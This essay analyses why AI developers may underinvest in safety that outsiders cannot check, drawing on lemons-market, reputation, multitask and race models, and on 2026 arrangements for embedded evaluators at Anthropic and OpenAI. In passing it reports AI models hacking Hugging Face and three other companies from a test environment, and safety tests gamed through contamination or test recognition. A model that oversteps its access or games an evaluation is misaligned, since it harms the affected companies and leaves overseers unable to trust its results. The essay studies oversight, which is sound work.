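Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a used-car market can collapse when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should then change hands. But because buyers can't tell the cars apart, all cars sell at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and buyers value the rest at an average of $450. At any price, buyers value the cars on offer at less than they would have to pay, so nobody sells a car.

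AI developers, unlike people selling used cars, choose the quality of what they sell. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a model they knew was safe and 60 for one they knew was unsafe, and half of all models are safe. If customers cannot tell which models are safe, they will pay 80 for any of them. If a safe model costs 90 to supply and an unsafe one 50, the careful developer loses 10 on each sale while the careless one earns 30. The careful developer has to cut its safety work or leave the market, so the share of safe models falls and the price drops towards 60. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a similar problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices.

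The market for AI models is unlikely to vanish like Akerlof's market for used cars, because customers can judge how well a model works by using it. They would keep buying, but developers would stop doing the safety work that customers can't see. Akerlof counts honest trade that never takes place as part of the cost of dishonesty. For AI, that would include safe models that nobody builds and sensitive work that a hospital or bank won't give to any model because it can't tell which ones are safe.

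### When a trusted test pays for safety

A test can restore the reward for quality if customers trust it and pay more for models that pass. Let c be the cost of safety work and P the premium that a pass earns. A safe system passes with probability a and an unsafe one with probability b. A developer that does the work expects to earn aP − c, and one that skips it expects bP. The test rewards safety only if

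(a − b) × P ≥ c

Suppose the premium is 100, safety work costs 30 and safe systems pass 95% of the time. If unsafe systems pass 20% of the time, a developer that does the safety work expects 65 after costs, and one that skips it expects 20. The reward for safety, (a − b) × P, is 75, well above the cost. If contamination or test recognition raises the unsafe pass rate to 90%, the first developer still expects 65, but the second expects 90. The reward falls to 5, and a developer that cares only about profit stops doing safety work.

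A fixed premium is a simplification, because customers who learn how weak a test is will pay less for a pass. Suppose they value a known safe system at 100 more than a known unsafe one, and half of all systems are safe. Using Bayes' rule, they would pay about 77 more for a system that passes the better test than for one that fails it, but only about 18 more on the weaker test. The reward for safety work is then about 58 on the better test and less than 1 on the weaker one, because the weaker test both narrows the gap in pass rates between safe and unsafe systems and shrinks the premium.

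Customers' expectations can also make the problem worse. If customers believe that no developer does the safety work, they learn nothing from a pass and pay no premium for it. Developers then have no reason to do the work, so the customers' belief turns out to be correct.

### Losses the developer avoids

Developers may invest in safety even when customers won't pay for it, because accidents are expensive for them too. If H is the expected loss that safety work saves the developer, the condition becomes

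(a − b) × P + H ≥ c

Suppose an accident would cost the developer 400, and safety work lowers the chance of one from 10% to 3%. The expected saving from safety work, H, is then 28. On the weaker test with the fixed premium, the developer gains 5 + 28 = 33, which exceeds the cost of 30, so it invests. If customers have learned to discount the test, the developer gains slightly less than 29, so it does not invest.

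H can be much smaller than the harm to everybody else. If the company in this example is worth only 400 and the accident would do 10,000 of damage, the same work saves the public 700 on average, but the company counts only 28 of it. Safety spending also depends on which kinds of harm lead to lawsuits. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which businesses that deploy AI hardly appear so far. A developer that learns from such losses will probably spend on copyright and image abuse before it spends on severe risks that have not yet produced a claim.

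Business customers may pay a developer for safer AI because accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Safer AI saves the agencies money, so the provider can charge them more. But each agency negotiates its own fee, and the provider gets only part of the saving.

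Suppose safety work costs the provider 60 and saves ten agencies 10 each. If the agencies pay by subscription and have as much bargaining power as the provider, the provider recovers only 50, so it declines to do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. The agencies tend to spend more on their own safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each one take business from the others.

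In Tsoy's model, everyone knows how much the provider has spent on safety, so the provider could underinvest even if customers believed every claim it made. The model covers minor, frequent errors but not catastrophic risk. It also assumes that the provider's reputation does not suffer when a customer's chatbot misbehaves.

### Reputation and the chance of being caught

A developer that cuts corners this year may lose customers once they find out. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat is enough to keep a seller honest without help from the courts. They found that it can fail even if every customer learns of any cheating before buying again. A firm that only breaks even has no future profit to lose, so it always does better by cheating. Customers have to pay more than the cost of good quality for the firm to have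 future profit to protect.

When customers may not find out, honesty pays if

chance of being caught × future profit lost ≥ saving from cheating

Suppose a trusted developer earns an extra 10 a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth 100 today. If skipping safety work saves 40 and the chance of being caught is 50%, the developer expects to lose 50 by cheating, so it stays honest. If the chance is 20%, it expects to lose only 20 and cheats.

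Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price premium that keeps sellers from cutting quality before buyers notice. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, shows how the premium depends on how quickly buyers discover the quality. If they always discover it after one year, the annual premium must be at least the interest rate times the saving from cutting quality, or 4 in this example. If they have only a 5% chance each year of discovering it, the premium must be 20 times as large, or 80. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may struggle to judge even after purchase, so reputation works worst for the kind of quality at issue here.

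A legal minimum standard lowers the premium needed to keep developers honest. If the law requires half of the safety work in the example, cheating saves only 20, and that premium falls from 80 to 40. This works only if the regulator can detect products below the minimum.

Recent incidents suggest that the chance of being caught can be low. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had also hacked three other companies some months before, when a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity itself. Neither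 company was cheating its customers in these incidents, but a developer that did cut corners could expect some of the consequences to go unnoticed for just as long.

A short horizon weakens reputation further. If the trusted developer expects to earn its extra 10 for only five more years, that income is worth about 38 today. With a 50% chance of being caught, cheating saves the developer 40 and has an expected loss of only 19. Klein and Leffler point out that reputation fails if the final year is known. The seller has no future sales to protect in that year, so it cheats. Buyers anticipate this and refuse to pay the premium that year, which removes the seller's reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the start. Reputation can still work if nobody knows which year will be the last.

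A decisive lead over competitors can have the same effect as a short horizon. Suppose the developer with the indefinite income thinks skipping safety work gives it a 70% chance of getting so far ahead that customers would keep buying even if they discovered the truth, because they would have no comparable alternative. The expected loss from being caught falls from 100 to 30, and with a 50% chance of being caught, cheating costs the developer only 15 on average. Any extra profit from the lead makes cheating more tempting.

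Expected growth has the opposite effect. If the extra 10 grows by 5% a year, it is worth 200 today instead of 100, so the developer has twice as much to lose. Klein and Leffler conclude that growing firms need smaller premiums to stay honest. AI companies that expect decades of growth should therefore guard their reputations closely, provided they also expect their customers to have alternatives.

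### One failure, many reputations

Customers who can't tell developers apart may blame all of them when one cheats. Suppose a serious failure would make five developers lose 40 each in future profits, or 200 in total, and one of them could prevent it by spending 60. The industry would gain 140 overall, but that developer would save only 40, so it would not spend the money. Because the other four would share the blame for a failure, they have a reason to press for common standards or pay for some of the work.

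*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) studies how groups come to have shared reputations. People see an individual's record imperfectly, so they also judge the individual by the group's past behaviour. Suppose a bank gives sensitive work only to AI developers it considers at least 70% likely to be careful, and it believes that 80% of developers are careful. Careful developers always have a clean public record, while careless ones have an 80% chance of having one. The bank then considers a developer with a clean record about 83% likely to be careful, and gives it the work.

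Now suppose a scandal convinces the bank that only half of developers are careful. Even if a developer has a clean record, the bank now sees only about a 56% chance that it is careful, so it won't hire that developer. This applies even to a new developer that had nothing to do with the scandal. Developers that are careful mainly to win business now have less reason to be careful.

This loss of trust can outlast its cause. In the 1993 version of the paper, Tirole examines a group whose members cheat during a single period of unusual temptation. Their damaged records leave them with less to gain from honesty, so they continue to cheat. Newcomers face the same suspicion because outsiders can't tell how long they have been members, and many cheat too. A brief crackdown does not restore trust, which returns only after a long enough period of good behaviour.

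Tirole's main example is corruption, which can involve thousands of officials. There are only a few leading AI developers, all well known, so customers can follow their individual records more easily. But commentators still judge the companies as a group. Freedman and Hadfield, for example, use incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to argue that no AI lab should be trusted to evaluate itself.

### Effort moves to what outsiders score

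Outsiders can see some safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests on a public test, but they see almost nothing of other work, such as checking that internal monitoring still runs. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months without affecting any published score.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain what happens when only some of a person's tasks are easy to measure. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating, which closely resembles benchmark contamination.

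A similar scheme can make AI less safe. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Each engineer who works on a public test prevents 2 units of harm to the public and saves the company 1. Each one who works on monitoring prevents 5 units and saves the company 3. If nobody rewards the test score, the company assigns all ten to monitoring and prevents 50 units of harm. If customers start paying 4 for each engineer's contribution to the score, an engineer is worth 5 to the company on the test and still 3 on monitoring. The company then moves all ten to the test, and the harm prevented falls to 20.

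This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same people. If the developer used the premium to hire more engineers, it could do both kinds. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, and they compete with product teams for computing power. The same problem can arise within training, as it did when Anthropic trained models on near-copies of its blackmail test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that rewards for a measurable task should be weaker when competing tasks are hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. They also find that an employer should assign measurable tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could follow this advice by giving monitoring to a team whose pay and promotion do not depend on published scores. Customers would find the advice harder to follow, because no single buyer decides how much the market rewards test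 scores.

### Evidence on who rewards safety

The size of the premium is an empirical question. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that some developers see little reward for evaluations that neither help the business nor satisfy a regulator.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between good and bad AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions across three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, assessing loans and identifying skin cancer. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten AI systems. The experimenters varied the share of bad systems and how much participants knew about them.

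With no information, participants picked bad systems about as often as they would have by chance. They delegated somewhat less when bad systems were common, but the drop was far too small to make the market collapse as in Akerlof's example. When the experimenters showed each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, participants avoided many of the bad systems but did not delegate significantly more often. The accuracy label also did not significantly raise their earnings when most of the systems were bad. A smaller group of 30 saw both accuracy and data quality and could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet delegated only 57.7% of decisions.

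These results suggest that even an incomplete label can shift business towards better suppliers, which a premium requires. Better information may do less to increase total business. But quality in the experiment meant accuracy, and participants earned money for correct answers. People might give less attention to a label about rare harms that mostly affect others. The experimenters also supplied honest labels, whereas a developer can train a model to do well on the test behind a label.

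Disclosure has changed behaviour in other markets. Erlei and colleagues review studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare also influenced patients' choices but led providers to select patients by risk, much as the multitask theory would predict. Most of this evidence comes from goods that customers can judge after using them.

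AI customers sometimes punish a developer over its safety policies even when it hasn't been careless. A developer could conclude from the outcry over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits that customers want honesty about restrictions, or simply that they want fewer restrictions.

Employees can reward safety work that customers never see, because they can judge the company by its monitoring as well as its scores. A researcher who accepts lower pay to work for a developer she considers careful makes safety cheaper for that company. Investors have more mixed motives, since an accident could ruin the company but faster research makes it more valuable.

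Insurers could turn safety into a direct saving by charging careful companies less. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes this and compares it to car insurance that takes account of a driver's history and the car's safety features. Many insurers are instead reducing their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced forms that, from January 2026, let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that by July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026)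 proposes four policy measures to strengthen the market for AI insurance.

The exclusions apply to ordinary business policies, so they mainly affect developers' customers. A blanket exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike, with no discount for good practice. It also leaves businesses to pay for their own AI accidents, which gives them more reason to look for a safer model. Some insurers still offer cover but charge more or ask more questions, according to the law firm Fenwick. They would reward safety if they charged less to businesses that gave good answers.

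Insurers that can't tell careful companies from careless ones face the same problem as buyers of used cars. Suppose careful companies cause average losses of 10 a year and careless ones 50, with equal numbers of each. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least 30 to cover its losses. If careful companies will pay no more than 15, they go without cover, and the insurer has to raise its price to 50 for the careless ones that remain. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers of catastrophic AI risk lack a trusted independent assessment that would let them tell the two apart.

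## Who gains when safety cannot be checked

Whether secrecy helps a weaker developer depends on how it is weak. When outsiders can't check safety, careless developers usually gain, and small, little-known developers that are careful usually lose. Developers whose models are less capable than their rivals' may gain or lose, depending mostly on how close the race is and how hostile the competitors are to each other.

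### Careless developers

Suppose customers would pay $90 a year for a model from a careful developer and $40 for one from a careless developer, and half of developers are careful. If customers can't tell them apart, they pay $65 for either. Careful developers lose $25 per customer, and careless ones gain $25. Customers pay the same in total as they would with full information, so the careless developers' gain comes entirely from the careful ones.

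A careless developer gains more when few others are careless. If 80% of developers are careful, customers pay $80, and a careless developer gains $40 per customer. If only 20% are careful, customers pay $50, and the gain falls to $10. If careful developers respond by cutting their own safety work, as in Akerlof's market, the gain disappears, because customers pay only $40 once every developer is careless.

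The gain from carelessness also depends on how often customers discover it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models developers that compete in rounds. With the values it mostly uses, the market is worth 4 in each round and safety work costs 1. Two careful developers split the market and earn 1 each after that cost. A careless developer works 1.5 times as fast, so against a careful rival it takes 60% of the market and earns 2.4. If customers discover its carelessness, it earns nothing that round. Within a single round against a careful rival, a careless developer earns more on average than a careful one unless the chance of discovery is above about 58%. The full model adds a prize for finishing first and a risk of disaster, which can change this result.

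### What changed when restaurants had to post grades

Los Angeles County is a real example of customers suddenly learning which restaurants were careful. Its inspectors had scored kitchens for years, and from January 1998 they also issued a letter grade, which restaurants had to display in the window if their city had adopted the rule. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspections to tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

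Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score, so a kitchen could get dirtier without losing business. Under mandatory posting, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Clean restaurants gained more than C-grade restaurants lost, which suggests that the grades increased total spending, perhaps because customers ate out more or paid more once they could identify a clean kitchen.

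Where posting was voluntary, careless restaurants could still go unnoticed. A-grade restaurants there gained only 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie point out that news coverage had emphasised mandatory posting, so customers may have misunderstood why a window had no card.

The study also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, but this finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that a major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. They also applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that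 admissions fell compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California.

Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to rule out the possibility that inspectors were marking more generously. Hygiene scores rose by about 5% under mandatory posting, and the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Without the hospital evidence, it is harder to know how much of this improvement came from cleaner kitchens rather than generous marking. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue results, so the evidence that clean restaurants gained customers is stronger than the evidence that food became safer. An AI safety label could likewise shift business to developers with good grades without reducing harm much.

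Customers also respond to how a grade is displayed. When the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9%.

### Small and little-known developers

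Customers who can't check quality often rely on a brand. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009), a later study of Los Angeles, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean. Franchised branches tended to take advantage of the chain's good name without doing as much to maintain it. Hygiene still improved significantly when the county introduced grades, so Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

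Brands give established AI developers a similar advantage. Suppose customers think a well-known developer is 80% likely to be careful and a newcomer 50% likely. At the prices above, they pay the well-known developer $80 and the newcomer $65. If both are careful, the well-known developer loses $10 per customer because customers can't check, and the newcomer loses $25. If both are careless, the well-known developer gains $40 per customer and the newcomer gains $25. A careless developer with a trusted name therefore profits most from secrecy.

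A trusted audit would let both careful developers charge $90, but much of its cost is the same however many customers a developer has. If the audit costs $2 million a year, the newcomer needs 80,000 customers to recover the money. The well-known developer needs 200,000, which is easy if it has 50 million. The newcomer would gain more per customer but may not be able to afford the audit. If only the well-known developer buys one, customers may treat the newcomer's missing audit as a bad sign and pay it even less than $65.

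Los Angeles avoided this problem because the county carried out the inspections, about 75,000 of them in 2003. In the second half of 1998, it also began letting each restaurant request one extra inspection a year for $161. For a restaurant with the average revenue of about $260,000, moving from a B to an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year. AI audits are much less routine. METR needed about eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic.

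Governments could pay for small developers' audits or exempt them. An exemption saves money, but it leaves careful and careless small developers looking alike. Simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues offer some support for starting with the largest companies. Careless behaviour was less common when a few developers competed with many others than when all had the same number of competitors. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of companies. Their suggestion relies on developers copying whichever competitors do well.

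Helping small developers could also make the AI race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety. An audit subsidy that keeps more developers in the race could have this effect, even if each developer it helps is careful.

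### Developers that are behind

A developer that is behind may want secrecy because its rivals will act on what they know about it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

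A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e) × s on average. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The leader stays ahead only if overtaking is worth no more than losing:

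s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can manage a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.8 lowers that chance to 20%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
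|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When enmity is 1, learning each other's capabilities doubles the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak. With full information, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are low, full information lowers the risk, because a modest lead is enough for the leader to be careful.

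In all these cases the most capable team wins, so secrecy never helps the other team overtake it. Secrecy can only make the winner more careful, which benefits the winner too.

Real races involve luck, which changes the effect of information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the weaker one sometimes wins. Its decisiveness parameter sets how much a lead matters. A performance lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 95% of the time at 6. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, full information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. In less decisive races, cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less, and states that learn they are far apart compete less.

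The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to decisive races between hostile rivals. It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, which fits much of AI development. But several companies sell models of similar ability, so a small lead has not yet kept the others out of the market.

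### Experiments with people and language models

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a simplified AI race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

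The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The results did not support the researchers' original hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players' odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice.

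The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, which assumed that a lead had the same effect whatever the players had just chosen, being ahead or behind made no significant difference. Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

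A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People also varied more than the models. When the researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven groups, human players appeared in all of them, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two.

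The models' choices are not good evidence of how cautious they would be in other settings. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the researchers told models to act as someone who likes risk instead of someone who avoids it. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran a full comprehension check on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its answers were correct 97% of the time when it had to recall the rules, but only 22% of the time when it had to work out how a move changed the race.

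These games also leave out the main problem, that safety cannot be checked, because players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. An experiment that hid safety choices from some pairs of players would be more informative. In the games, only a winner or a player who tied for first could suffer a setback, so a player certain to lose could choose the unsafe option without risk. This gives players who are behind a reason to be reckless that real developers may not have. A company in third place can still cause an accident, which can harm people outside the race.

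### Rival states and open-weight developers

A state that is behind can use secrecy to look stronger than it is, but its rival may respond by racing harder. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The bluff hid Soviet weakness for a few years, but it also helped to prompt a rapid American buildup. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

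South Africa used secrecy to hide its strength. It built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and because its rivals did not know how far it had got, they did not start a race. Openness had the opposite effect in 1957, when the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite. The United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but other political causes also contributed to each outcome.

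Secrecy also makes it hard for a leader to convince others that it is holding back. Suppose a trailing state would get 10 if both sides held back, 8 if it raced alone, 4 if both raced, and 0 if it held back while the leader raced. If p is the chance that the leader is holding back, holding back is worth 10p to the trailing state and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). The trailing state therefore holds back only if p is above two-thirds. If it can't check and thinks the chance is 50%, it races, even though it would prefer that both sides held back.

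Proof of restraint helps in this example because the state that is behind races mainly out of fear. If racing alone were worth 12 to it instead of 8, it would race whatever it believed, and it would see proof that the leader had slowed down only as an opportunity. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is too careful gives its rival a chance to overtake it. The rival's ability also matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if a state that is behind is not very capable, or if the two sides are only moderately hostile, it waits until it catches up before using a risky technology.

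Governments have few ready ways to check each other's AI work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that inspectors could begin counting AI chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research. Sealed hardware could let one country test another's model without copying it, but they warned that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

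Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and test the models without permission. This lets a little-known developer earn trust without paying for an audit, but rivals can also see how far the developer has got. The weights do not reveal how the company monitors its internal models or what went wrong during training. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, so good test results for the original are weak evidence about altered copies.

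### When each answer holds

Careless developers gain from secrecy as long as customers expect most developers to be careful and rarely find out which ones are not. A clear, compulsory grade removes much of that gain, but the Los Angeles results suggest a voluntary one may not.

Small careful developers gain from checks if someone else pays for the checks or if the price depends on a developer's size. If every developer pays the same high price, checks can strengthen the largest companies even more than brands do. Small careless developers are better off with secrecy in either case.

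For a developer that is behind, it matters whether outsiders are checking its capability or its safety. In the race models, which are about capability, hiding capability can prevent a dangerous contest when hostile rivals are close and a small lead decides the race. Openness is more likely to calm both sides if the gap is large or luck matters a lot. Evidence about safety could help a careful developer win customers or reassure a frightened rival without revealing how close the race is. But safety and capability are hard to check separately, because a test for dangerous capabilities also shows how capable a model is.

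## How AI companies have responded to doubt

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that the models that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies had lacked some of the protections used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may therefore not represent how they use a model.

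Developers have responded to doubt by giving outsiders access, publishing accounts of failures and signing joint promises. OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. These responses differ in how easily the public can learn bad news that the company would prefer to keep private.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's evaluators

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators are to report incidents, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

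Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could keep it by letting an outside firm test a finished model for a week.

Anthropic wants evaluators to see the safety material that it can't publish and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving METR such access. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools similar to that of its risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions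 within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls within one of them.

Giving up the veto matters because a company can use it to hide criticism. Suppose METR writes 100 reviews and 30 are critical. If the company blocks half of the critical ones, readers see 70 favourable reviews and 15 critical ones, so 18% appear critical instead of 30%. Anthropic had a veto over an earlier METR review, which covered the misalignment chapter of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and stated that Anthropic had made no redactions and that none of their conclusions had changed.

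That review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, which left little to redact. METR's study of research speed, published two weeks later, drew on far more internal data and was heavily redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

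METR still gave readers a figure that Anthropic had not. Using numbers in the private version of the company's August report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public statement that the figure was below two. In the letter to the British parliamentary committee, White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions of METR's study.

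Anthropic's two other evaluators are SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Both companies plan to spend heavily on this work. Accenture brings staff and experience of how businesses use AI. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an alarming finding could hurt its other work. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreement yet on what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

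### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It already used outside testers and had published an account of their confidentiality and publication terms. The new assessors work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

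The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, announcements by Apollo Research and Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks a term that does not appear in any of these sources.

| Developer and evaluator | Access | Publication | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
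| Anthropic and METR | Six people on site, with tools similar to those of the company's own risk assessors | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories | METR takes no payment | Ongoing, under the September pledge |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Testing of models, alignment and safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's as the aim | No agreed standard for reporting | No settled funding system | Investment planned over five years |
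| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people on site; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo generally charges a market rate | Four months |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal activity of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Some findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | — | — |
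| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | — | METR takes no payment | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected internal tests | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks from early December |

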